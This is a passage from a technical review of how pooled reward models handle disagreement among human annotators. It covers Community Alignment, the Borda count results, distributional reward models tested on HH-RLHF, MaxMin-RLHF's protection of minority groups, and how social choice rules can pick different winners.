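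Later work has found a difference by education, though the cause is unclear. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model on each of 25 subsets of Community Alignment's English data, leaving each annotator out of five subsets. The models were worse at predicting the choices of unseen annotators who had at most finished secondary school. Almost all of those annotators came from a second recruitment wave, which Meta ran five months after the first and aimed at under-represented groups. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or topics, so either education or something else about the second wave could explain the result.

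The MixDPO paper reports a similar pattern for ordinary DPO, which favoured the chosen response less clearly for small education groups. The paper counts 3,196 annotators, which suggests that it used an earlier release without the second wave, so recruitment would not explain the result. The result might be due to chance, since the test used only 425 comparisons and few of them can have come from the smallest groups. Neither analysis shows that less educated annotators prefer opposite responses, because a model can also predict a group poorly when it has seen few of the group's labels or when those labels are noisy.

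Differences between countries have been harder to find. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained separate models on the Indian and Brazilian parts of Community Alignment and compared the values in their answers with cultural profiles from a survey of middle managers. Training brought the Indian model moderately closer to its country's profile but did not help the Brazilian one. The researchers, who were presenting a rival dataset, argue that Community Alignment mostly records preferences about generic chatbot responses rather than cultural values. Movva's analysis only partly supports this, since the responses do differ in values. Meta's survey suggests another reason. If people within a country disagree as much as people across countries, a model trained on one country's labels has little distinctive to learn.

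### Whether diverse responses exaggerate conflict

Community Alignment cannot be used to estimate how often conflict arises in ordinary use. Its instructions encouraged people to talk about topics such as religion, family and politics, and its responses differ in values by design. A chatbot asked for productivity tips would rarely offer one answer about duty to family and another about personal freedom.

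Meta's survey gives this objection some support. People chose the default response 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. An even split among the four responses would have given it 25%. Many people were evidently content with what an ordinary model produces, and the 41% figure excludes those choices. People may also have chosen the default for reasons unrelated to values, since a response written to express a particular outlook can sound forced.

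Ordinary responses have the opposite bias. Someone who wants a religious condolence but is offered only secular ones cannot record that preference, so the labels understate how many people would prefer something else. Annotators may rarely disagree about a chatbot's current responses even when many users would prefer one it never gives.

Community Alignment could help estimate that second quantity, because every first turn presents the default alongside three alternatives. Researchers could count how often each annotator passes over the default and check whether the same people keep choosing the same kind of alternative. A group that consistently preferred one kind of alternative would lose something by getting the default, even if its members had never disagreed with anyone about the responses an ordinary chatbot offers.

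## HH-RLHF: what a reward model learns when the source of conflict is hidden

A pooled reward model gives responses a single ranking even when annotators disagree. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators followed separate instructions for judging some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. If a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, the helpfulness instructions favour an answer and the harmlessness instructions favour a refusal. The reward model receives the prompt and the responses, but not the instructions the annotator followed.

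*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the instruction given to the annotator, the annotator's identity, facts that only the annotators know, such as the date, and momentary errors of judgment. Hidden context is broader than preference conflict because it includes label noise.

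In their notation, u(a, z) is the utility of response a in hidden context z. If z is the annotator, u(a, z) is how much that annotator values a. Pooled labels show only how often a has a higher utility than another response b, not how much higher.

### Why pooled scores follow average wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. They assume that the developer has unlimited labels, that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

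The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, a small change to any one score cannot reduce the loss. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, this gives one equation for each response a:

sum of σ(score of a − score of c) over all other responses c = sum of the actual shares preferring a to c

The model's predicted average win rate for each response must therefore equal the actual one. If a's score were no higher than b's, the model would predict that a does no better than b against any opponent, so a's predicted average would be no higher than b's. So if a actually wins more often than b on average, a must have the higher score.

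*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key equation behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. When all players meet equally often, Zermelo's method ranks them by their number of wins.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Response a wins 60% of comparisons against each of the others, so its average win rate is 60%. Response b wins 40% against a and 100% against c, for an average of 70%. Response c wins 40% against a and none against b, for an average of 20%. The pooled model gives b the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer a to b.

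Solving the equations for this example gives the model's prediction for each pair:

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first response | Pooled model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 60% | 42% |
| a and c | 60% | 78% |
| b and c | 100% | 82% |

The two predictions for a, 42% and 78%, average 60%, which is a's actual win rate. But one score per response cannot reproduce all three shares, and the scores that fit best reverse the majority's choice between a and b.

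Response a beats each of the others head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over such a winner as one of the known ways Borda count can fail. The case for b is that every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. They also cite the standard criticism that it can reward bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

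### How the other responses change the winner

Including c changes the result, even though nobody ranks it first and everybody prefers b to it. Without c, the annotators compare only a and b, and a wins with 60%.

Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem that doesn't assume all pairs are equally likely. In that version, opponents that the developer samples more often count more toward a response's average. In the example, b scores highest only if c makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Adding a second copy of c would raise b's average from 0.7 to 0.8 and leave a's at 0.6.

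Chatbots often produce several versions of the same answer, so duplicates are a realistic problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a modified loss that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. Developers who use it must still choose how to measure similarity, since two answers can share most of their words but differ in one that changes the meaning.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different political groups preferred each answer option, then calculated Borda counts from simulated comparisons. For 306 questions (20%), they could change the ranking by changing how often each option appeared, and for 136 they could change the winner. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. Collecting more labels in the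 same way would not remove this effect. Survey options are, however, a rough substitute for chatbot responses.

Combining the labels before training also changes the voting rule. If several annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the reward model follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, a wins both of its contests, so it ranks first. This method doesn't work when each pair has only one label.

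Real reward models also depart from the theorem because they can't score each response independently, since the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model, with fixed features and one trainable layer, can rank two responses in the opposite order even when every annotator agrees on them. Other comparisons may pull the shared parameters in the opposite direction.

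HH-RLHF also has only two responses in each comparison, so the one with the higher average is the majority's choice. The Borda effect can therefore arise only when the model generalizes from similar responses in other comparisons, for instance about refusals in general. The theorem gives the direction in which pooling pushes the scores, but not the exact ranking that a trained model will produce.

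### Reasons to misreport

Under Borda count, annotators can benefit from misreporting their preferences. In the example, b comes first because everyone prefers it to c. The 60% who want a could claim to prefer c to b. If a third of them (20% of all annotators) did so, b's average would fall to 0.6 and tie with a's. If more did, a would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences, but they do not report any annotators doing so. A paid annotator who sees a pair once and doesn't know how others will choose has little reason to misreport. Organised users who rate a public chatbot's answers might have a motive to do so and be numerous enough to influence the model.

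A different voting rule would not remove the incentive to misreport. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) covers rules that treat all voters alike and respect unanimous preferences. With five or more options and an even number of voters, every such rule gives someone a reason to misreport in some situation.

### What happens to strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for university. The company trains the chatbot on users' preferences, so it learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some low-income students no longer learn how they could afford to study.

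Suppose that when an answer mentions the grant, 80% of users lose 1 point of utility and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10 points. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 points, since 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of the labels favour the answer that leaves it out, and those labels would be the same if the low-income students gained 100 points.

The researchers also show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. A person's top-ranked response therefore counts the same whether they desperately need it or only mildly prefer it.

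Pooling can even favor a response that has neither majority support nor the highest average utility. In the three-response example, suppose everyone values b at 3 and c at 2, while the 60% group values a at 10 and the 40% group values it at 0. The rankings are unchanged, so b still comes first, even though the majority prefers a and its average utility is 6, twice that of b. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a close variant of these numbers in one of their proofs.

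Shirali and colleagues give an example in which medium-length summaries have the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility. One third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. Under the example's assumptions, a medium summary wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative.

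Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the intensity of preferences has one advantage. Borda count doesn't give people more influence for caring more, whereas a rule that followed average utility would give great influence to people with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

Pooling ranks responses by average utility, as developers hope, if the differences between each annotator's utility and the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent from one response to another. A further mild condition rules out unusual distributions. Random misjudgments may come close to meeting these conditions.

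Preference conflict usually breaks these conditions. People's utilities vary much more for the grant information than for ordinary advice. Someone who values one religious condolence more than average will probably value the next one more too, so the differences aren't independent. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so pooling may still give the right order when they fail.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot show

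Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited labels. Their proof compares two populations. In the first, half of the people value response b 3 points more than a, and the other half value it 1 point less, so b is better by 1 point on average. In the second, half value b 1 point more and the other half value it 3 points less, so a is better by 1 point on average. If people always choose the response they value more, both populations split 50–50. Any method must then give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for at least one.

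This version assumes that people always choose consistently. Inconsistent choices would make it possible to distinguish the two populations by their labels, because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. If each person chose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, b would win 61% of comparisons in the first population and 39% in the second.

But this does not solve the problem in general. Suppose 60% of people choose response b over response a in 80% of comparisons, and the other 40% choose b in only 5%. The pooled share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group values b 1.39 points more than a and the second values it 2.94 points less, so a is better by 0.35 points on average. If we swap the names of the two responses, the pooled share is still 0.5, but b is better. Shirali and colleagues prove that the average ranking cannot be recovered under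 any choice rule in which the probability of choosing a response changes smoothly with the difference in utility.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) makes a stronger assumption, that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response, with weights that differ between people. Under this assumption, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest total utility. Measuring how unequally the benefits are distributed takes more than one comparison per person, so a developer who wanted to protect the worst-off users would need to collect more.

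Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility can be lost because of the missing information. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter for how decisive people are. When that parameter is 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. At this setting, with one comparison per person, every training method has some population for which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average utility.

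When people are very decisive, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad as this unavoidable loss. It can become exponentially worse when developers limit how far the chatbot may move from its starting model. Nash learning, which trains a chatbot to win comparisons against any rival instead of maximising one score, has the best worst-case guarantee any method can achieve. These losses occur in populations chosen to make the method fail, and Gölz and colleagues do not present them as typical.

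### What annotator IDs add and what they cost

A persistent ID links one person's repeated judgments, which can reveal differences between people that the pooled share hides. In the last example, a randomly chosen person who judged the pair twice, afresh each time, would have a 38.5% chance of choosing b both times, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent.

Shirali and colleagues use such links to correct DPO. When people's preferences vary widely, averaging their choices generally pulls the share who prefer a given response towards 50%, so the learned gap between two responses' scores is smaller than the average gap across people. The researchers train an extra model on pairs of labels from the same person, estimate how much preferences vary, and adjust the DPO loss to account for that variation.

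The correction is approximate because it uses only the amount of variation. It cannot distinguish the two mirror-image populations, which have the same pooled share and variation. A third judgment from each person would help, since the chance of choosing b three times is 31% in one population and 35% in the other. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* shows that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, but again only if utilities depend on known features in the assumed way.

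Shirali and colleagues also offer an exact method, which requires a label from every type of user on every pair and trains only on the pairs where all types agree. This works because people with strong preferences rarely choose against them, so the response everyone agrees on is usually the one those people prefer.

If one type of annotator values b 3 points more than a, and an equally common type values it 1 point less, then under the Bradley–Terry model both types choose b 25.6% of the time and both choose a 3.5% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these figures is 2, and dividing by the two types gives the true average difference of 1.

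The types disagree in the other 71% of cases, and the method discards all of those labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any exact method that trains the chatbot directly on the labels, as DPO does, must discard the labels where types disagree. The method also depends on people being inconsistent exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If both types always chose according to their preferences, they would never agree on this pair, and the method would learn nothing from it.

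For their tests, the researchers simulated users by relabelling HH-RLHF as if a third of annotators preferred long texts, a third medium and a third short. An ordinary pooled reward model ordered test pairs by average utility 89.6% of the time, and the exact method raised this to 93.9%. For chatbots trained directly on the labels, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To create the exact method's training data, the researchers redrew simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. The comparison therefore doesn't count the discarded labels, which real annotators would have to produce.

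A third method trains a separate reward model for each type, averages their scores, and uses the averages to relabel the data. It can use every label, but the developer has to train and store a model for each type. The developer also has to know each annotator's type. An ID alone isn't enough to determine that, so the developer needs metadata, demographic or otherwise, or enough labels from each person to infer it.

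All three methods aim to maximise average utility, and they infer how strongly people care from how consistently they choose. They can therefore overestimate a careful annotator's mild preference and underestimate a careless annotator's strong one. Shirali and colleagues add that whether to maximise the average is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

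### Reward models that score a range

When a dataset has no IDs, developers can still look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional reward models for this purpose. One version gives each response an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, s. It treats a comparison as if it drew one score at random from each response's range, with the higher draw winning:

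P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ of a − μ of b) / √(s² of a + s² of b) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Training uses the same loss as a Bradley–Terry model, but this formula gives the probability of the annotator's choice. If two averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that the response with the higher average wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, the prediction falls to 64%.

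The other version assigns each response a probability distribution over ten evenly spaced scores. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response gets a higher score than the rejected one, with ties counting as half.

A 64% share in a single pair could come from wide ranges or from averages that are close together, so the model has to infer which from many comparisons. A response with a wide range will sometimes beat much better responses and sometimes lose to much worse ones. The formula also assumes the two scores are independent, although one annotator judged both responses and may like or dislike them for the same reason.

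To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers use r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within responses)

An r² of 1 would mean the prompt and response completely determine the score. At 0.6, the model attributes 40% of the variation in the score to hidden context. Hidden context includes careless mistakes, so a low r² does not by itself show that annotators' preferences conflict.

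### The test on HH-RLHF

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained these models on the helpfulness labels alone, the harmlessness labels alone, and both together:

| Labels used for training | r², average and standard deviation | r², ten possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest when the training data mixed the two instructions, so the models could be used to detect the hidden factor without being given any information about it. No fixed value of r² indicates a problem, because one version gives 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone and the other gives 0.53 for the mixture. Developers can still compare datasets using the same version.

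The researchers had to alter the data to get this result. In the original dataset, most helpfulness prompts are harmless requests, while most harmlessness prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour. A reward model could therefore predict the instruction from the prompt, so the context was not really hidden. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When given the same instruction as the annotators, GPT-3.5 agreed with their labels 63% of the time. The r² figures are therefore based on a mixture of human and machine labels.

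The hidden factor in this test was the instruction, not the annotator's identity. HH-RLHF does not include annotator IDs, so nobody can use the public data to check how much of the remaining variation comes from lasting differences between annotators. The two instructions also conflict sharply on harmful prompts, which should make their effect easier to detect than differences in taste. On MultiPref, where annotators disagreed with each other, distributional models were only modestly better than chance at identifying the pairs that strongly divided them.

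Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested whether the ranges could make a reward model safer. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs after training on helpfulness labels, 3.7% after training on harmlessness labels, and 25.1% after training on both.

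They then ranked each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the average. With both kinds of labels, this reduced the share of harmful responses ranked first to 20.3% for the version with a standard deviation (only about nine fewer of the 187 pairs) and 13.4% for the version with ten scores (about 22 fewer). Accuracy on helpfulness fell from the ordinary model's 68.2% to 66.4% and 66.2%, respectively. When ranking by average score, the distributional models put harmful responses first more often than the ordinary model did, at 30.5% and 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the low end of the distribution.

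For the prompt about the stop sign, the model gave the harmful answer a higher average score than the refusal but also a wider range, so ranking the responses by the low end of their ranges put the refusal first. This is sensible for a response that is helpful under one instruction and harmful under another. Applied to differences between annotators, the same rule would penalise a religious condolence that some people value greatly and others dislike, even if its average score were the highest.

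## MaxMin-RLHF: what a minority group loses

A pooled reward model ranks responses roughly by Borda count, but this does not show how much any particular group loses. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive a lower limit on that loss and, as a remedy, propose training the chatbot for whichever group it currently serves worst. All the annotators in their experiments were simulated.

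### Pooling as a weighted average

For any pair of responses, the pooled preference is an average of the groups' preferences, with each group weighted by the labels it supplies:

pooled share preferring response 1 = sum over all groups u of η(u) × p(u)

Here p(u) is the share of group u's labels that prefer response 1, and η(u) is the share of all labels that come from group u. Ten annotators who each label 1,000 pairs therefore count as much as 1,000 annotators who each label ten.

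In the earlier two-group example, the pooled share of 62% is 18 points from group A's 80% and 42 points from group B's 20%. With two groups, each group's distance from the pooled share is the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the labels. Group A supplies 70% of the labels, so group B's distance is 60 × 0.7 = 42 points.

To extend this to more groups, Chakraborty and colleagues measure how distinctive group u is relative to some other group j:

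ε = distance between u and j − largest distance between j and any group except u

For a single pair of responses, the distance between two groups is the difference between the shares of each group that prefer response 1. If u and j are the only groups, the second term is zero and ε is the distance between them.

The researchers assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Call the weights that best fit the pooled labels φ, and those that best fit group u's labels φ(u). The two sets of weights differ by at least:

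‖φ − φ(u)‖ ≥ ε × (1 − η(u)) / 4D

The bars denote the length of the difference, and D is an upper limit on the length of any response's feature vector. The minimum mismatch grows as the group becomes more distinctive or supplies fewer of the labels.

### What "impossibility" means

The paper then turns from reward models to chatbots. A group's alignment gap is the reward it would get from a chatbot trained on its labels alone, minus the reward it gets from the pooled chatbot, with the penalty for leaving the starting model subtracted from both. The proof leads to this bound:

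alignment gap for group u ≥ λ / (64 β² L D²) × [ε × (1 − η(u))]²

As before, β sets the strength of the penalty. L is the reciprocal of the lowest probability that the chatbot may give any response. λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the responses' features, and it is zero if some change in the weights would leave every score unchanged. The published theorem omits the square on the last bracket, although its proof squares the earlier result. Since the bracket is at most 1, the published lower bound on the gap is larger than the proof supports.

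Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, meaning that the pooled chatbot cannot match the one that would be best for group u. The group may still find the pooled chatbot useful. A different training method would not necessarily close the gap, because if two groups' ideal chatbots differ, any single chatbot, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, falls short for at least one of them.

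The bound applies only when ε is positive, so some group j must be further from u than from any other group. In the proof, u counts as the minority because of its distance from the other groups, regardless of its size.

This condition excludes many groups that lose heavily. Suppose one group gives 80% of the labels and prefers response 1 in 90% of them, while two small groups give 10% each and prefer it in 12% and 10% of theirs. The pooled share is 74.2%, more than 60 points from either small group. The two small groups are almost equally far from the large one, so ε is two points for the more extreme of them and negative for the other. The bound therefore guarantees that the more extreme group is at least 1.8 points from the pooled share, when the true distance is 64.2, and it guarantees nothing for the other group.

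The proof also assumes that one reward model can reproduce the pooled shares exactly, which is often false with three or more responses, and it omits the rescaling term in the formula for the best chatbot. The main conclusion still holds, because the gap exactly equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the pooled chatbot from the group's ideal one. In the two-group example with β at 1, group A loses 0.09 points of reward and group B loses 0.42. With β at 0.1, A loses 0.01 and B loses 1.37, almost all of the 1.39 points by which it prefers response 2.

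### What the pooled model did to simulated minorities

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the majority's labels, 80% of the total, by choosing the more positive text. The minority's labels always went to the shorter text. After ordinary RLHF with one reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

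These groups' preferences did not strictly conflict, since neither cared about the other's criterion and a short, positive review would have pleased both. The pooled labels also contained some evidence for brevity. If length is unrelated to sentiment, the majority picks the shorter text half the time and the minority always does, so the shorter text wins 60% of comparisons.

The second experiment came closer to real conflict. GPT-4 played annotators with opposite instructions, such as to prefer answers a primary school pupil could understand or answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. Each group had 30 simulated annotators for training and ten for testing. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of the two groups and measured how often a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the overall accuracy on test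 data with the same mix of groups as the training data.

| Majority to minority | Majority's choices predicted | Minority's choices predicted | Overall, same mix as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss appears as soon as the other group is twice as large. A developer who tested the 10:1 model on data with the same imbalance would see 68.9% accuracy, about the same as for the balanced model. They would have no reason to suspect that the 10:1 model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance. The simulated groups must have agreed on many pairs, because a single reward model's accuracy averages only 50% across two groups that always disagree.

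### Sorting annotators and training for the worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF does not need demographic data. It infers the groups from annotators' choices by expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and refitting a model of each group:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. For every annotator, the algorithm multiplies together the probabilities that a reward model gives to that person's choices. It assigns the person to the model with the highest product.
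3. It retrains each reward model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it, then repeats the sorting until the groups stop changing.
4. During chatbot training, it calculates each group's average reward for the chatbot's current responses, updates the chatbot to raise the lowest one, and checks again which group is lowest.

Suppose an annotator has made ten choices. The first reward model gives eight of them a probability of 70% each and the other two 30% each, and the second model does the reverse. The product of the ten probabilities is about 160 times as high under the first model, so assigning the annotator to that model is fairly safe. After one choice the ratio would be only 2.3, so the method needs persistent annotator IDs and several labels from each person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes versions of DPO that infer annotator types in a similar way and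 train a chatbot for each type.

With GPT-2, the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. With the larger model, Tulu2-7B, the algorithm had sorted every simulated annotator correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged the trained chatbots' answers against the original model's from each group's point of view:

| Simulated preference | MaxMin win rate | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10:1 |
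|---|---|---|---|
| Simple enough for a young pupil (majority) | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| For PhD students only (minority) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise (majority) | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Very informative (minority) | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly and funny (majority) | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly (minority) | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin's win rate for the minority groups was 10 to 15 points higher than that of models trained on pooled data with a 10:1 split between groups. But the paper describes its simulated annotators as evenly split before the researchers skewed the data for the pooled models, so the equal-groups column looks like the fairer comparison, and there the advantage is one to eight points. Each test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, although all six differences favour MaxMin.

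### A smaller test in 2026

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues tested only the step of separating the reward models in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026). They simulated 60 raters in three groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of choices on held-out raters, no better than guessing. Separate models for three inferred groups predicted 67.9%.

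The paper calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each had 20 raters, so the result shows that pooling can fail when groups want incompatible things, even if none outnumbers another. The researchers also report that the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. This is weak evidence of greater fairness, because with about 80 test comparisons per group, chance alone would produce a gap of around nine points. They did not train a chatbot or apply a worst-off rule.

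### If the inferred groups are wrong

Chakraborty and colleagues set the algorithm to find two groups, which matched the number in their data. With real annotators, nobody knows the right number. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. With too few groups, people with different preferences still share a reward model, so the minority within a group loses out just as it did in the full pool. With too many, each model has little data and may learn its annotators' mistakes.

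Gopinadh and colleagues tried two to six groups and chose three, the true number, using a measure of how cleanly the groups separate. But the inferred groups matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true groups were distinct by design, and real annotators rarely divide so neatly.

Inferred groups may also have little to do with demographic ones. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, length was the most common source of disagreement, so an algorithm that sorts people into two groups might well separate those who like long answers from those who like short ones. The worst-off rule would then protect whichever group the chatbot served worse. A small ethnic group whose members disagreed about length would be split between the two, and any preference its members shared would be outvoted in both.

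Developers can instead define the groups by demographic traits, but a reward model for all women, for example, would average over the wide disagreement among women that the US–German study found. The better grouping depends on whether the aim is to satisfy as many tastes as possible or to avoid serving a particular community badly.

### When a group is very small

The smaller a group is, the fewer labels its reward model can learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with progressively smaller minorities and found that MaxMin needed a minority of about 20% to bring the two groups close to parity. In a second version, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted mostly positive sentiment with some brevity. The minority's average score fell from 0.673 when the group made up 20% of the data to 0.590 when it made up 1%. Training with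 the true preferences would have given the minority a score of 0.808.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns one set of features from everyone's labels and separate weights on those features for each group. A small group can then benefit from other groups' labels when they share a taste, here brevity. At 1%, the minority's score rose to 0.687. In a test on school math problems, sharing helped minorities of up to 10%, but ordinary MaxMin did better for minorities of 15% and 20%. These groups were also simulated, and the researchers gave the algorithm each annotator's group.

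A tiny group whose preferences the developer does know raises the opposite problem, because the worst-off rule ignores its size. In the two-group example, if both groups' scores are centred on zero, the rule produces each response half the time, whether group B supplies 30% of the labels or 1%. With β at 1, the losses compared with each group's ideal chatbot are:

| Group B's share of labels | Method | Group A's loss | Group B's loss | Average loss |
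|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Pooled | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 30% | Worst-off rule | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1% | Pooled | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 1% | Worst-off rule | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

At 30%, halving B's loss costs little on average. At 1%, the average loss rises more than twentyfold.

The example also depends on centring the scores. Labels fix only the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to all of group A's scores would fit the labels equally well. B would then always count as worst off, and the chatbot would learn from B alone. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024), a general statistics paper, instead minimises the largest regret, where a group's regret is how far the result falls short of what would be best for that group. Adding a constant to a group's scores does not change its regret. Comparing regrets still assumes that a point of reward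 means the same to each group, which may be false if one group simply chooses more consistently.

Careless annotators could also cause trouble. If the algorithm put people who click at random into their own group, the ideal reward model for that group would give every response the same score, say zero, and no training could raise it. If the other groups' scores also averaged zero under the starting model, the best choice under the worst-off rule would be to leave the chatbot untrained, since any change would add to the penalty without raising the lowest score.

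### Majority, average or worst-off

More data would solve some of these problems, but it would not settle whose loss should count most. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first response wins under the worst-off rule and under Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). If the second response were worth 5 to the half who prefer it, it would win on average and on Nash welfare but still lose under the worst-off rule.

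Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show that even rules based only on rankings can disagree completely. In their example, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three recognised election rules each pick a different winner here. Borda count elects C. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then elects A over B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the head-to-head results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It discards the narrowest win, A's over B, and elects B.

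Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose such a rule openly, whereas ordinary RLHF applies one without stating it. They also question whether every evaluator should have equal weight, since some may be more experienced than others. When people disagree, developers could also build several chatbots instead of one for everybody. The researchers warn that this may divide people unnecessarily, and that it doesn't work where one system has to serve a whole country.

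Any rule that gives extra weight to dissatisfied people also rewards them for exaggerating. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators according to how their feedback affects the result, so that reporting honestly is their best strategy. Annotators in this scheme give a probability for each answer instead of choosing one.

### When averaging is a mistake

Coyne argues that overriding a minority is a fault only if annotators have certain roles. If their job is to apply the designers' judgment to new cases, a minority that disagrees with the designers has no claim to influence, and worries about representation are "simply misplaced". If their job is to provide evidence about a fact, a majority vote can be sensible, because many independent judgments are usually more reliable than one. A varied group of annotators still matters for questions about harm, since the people affected may notice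 dangers that others miss.

Averaging becomes a problem when annotators provide evidence about what a community thinks, because a single verdict misreports a divided community. It is also a problem when annotators have authority to decide on the community's behalf, since fairness may then require giving a minority more weight. Coyne places a method similar to MaxMin under authority because its designers defend prioritising the groups with the worst losses as equal treatment.

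Authority does not automatically justify the worst-off rule. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual way to settle disagreements, and that people have more reason to accept it when they lose some votes and win others. The minorities in the MaxMin experiments could not expect to win any, because the same simulated people were outnumbered on every prompt. That supports giving a lasting minority some protection, though not necessarily as much as the worst-off rule provides.

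By Coyne's criteria, however, developers need not defer to anyone on most of what those experiments test. Reading level, length and friendliness are questions of style, and Coyne thinks a company may generally decide how its own product talks. The case for sharing authority is stronger when the question is whether a chatbot should take a side in a political controversy. Even then, annotators can speak for the public only if the developer selects them at random or as a representative sample and agrees to be bound by their decisions.

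## PRISM-X: what pooling costs real users

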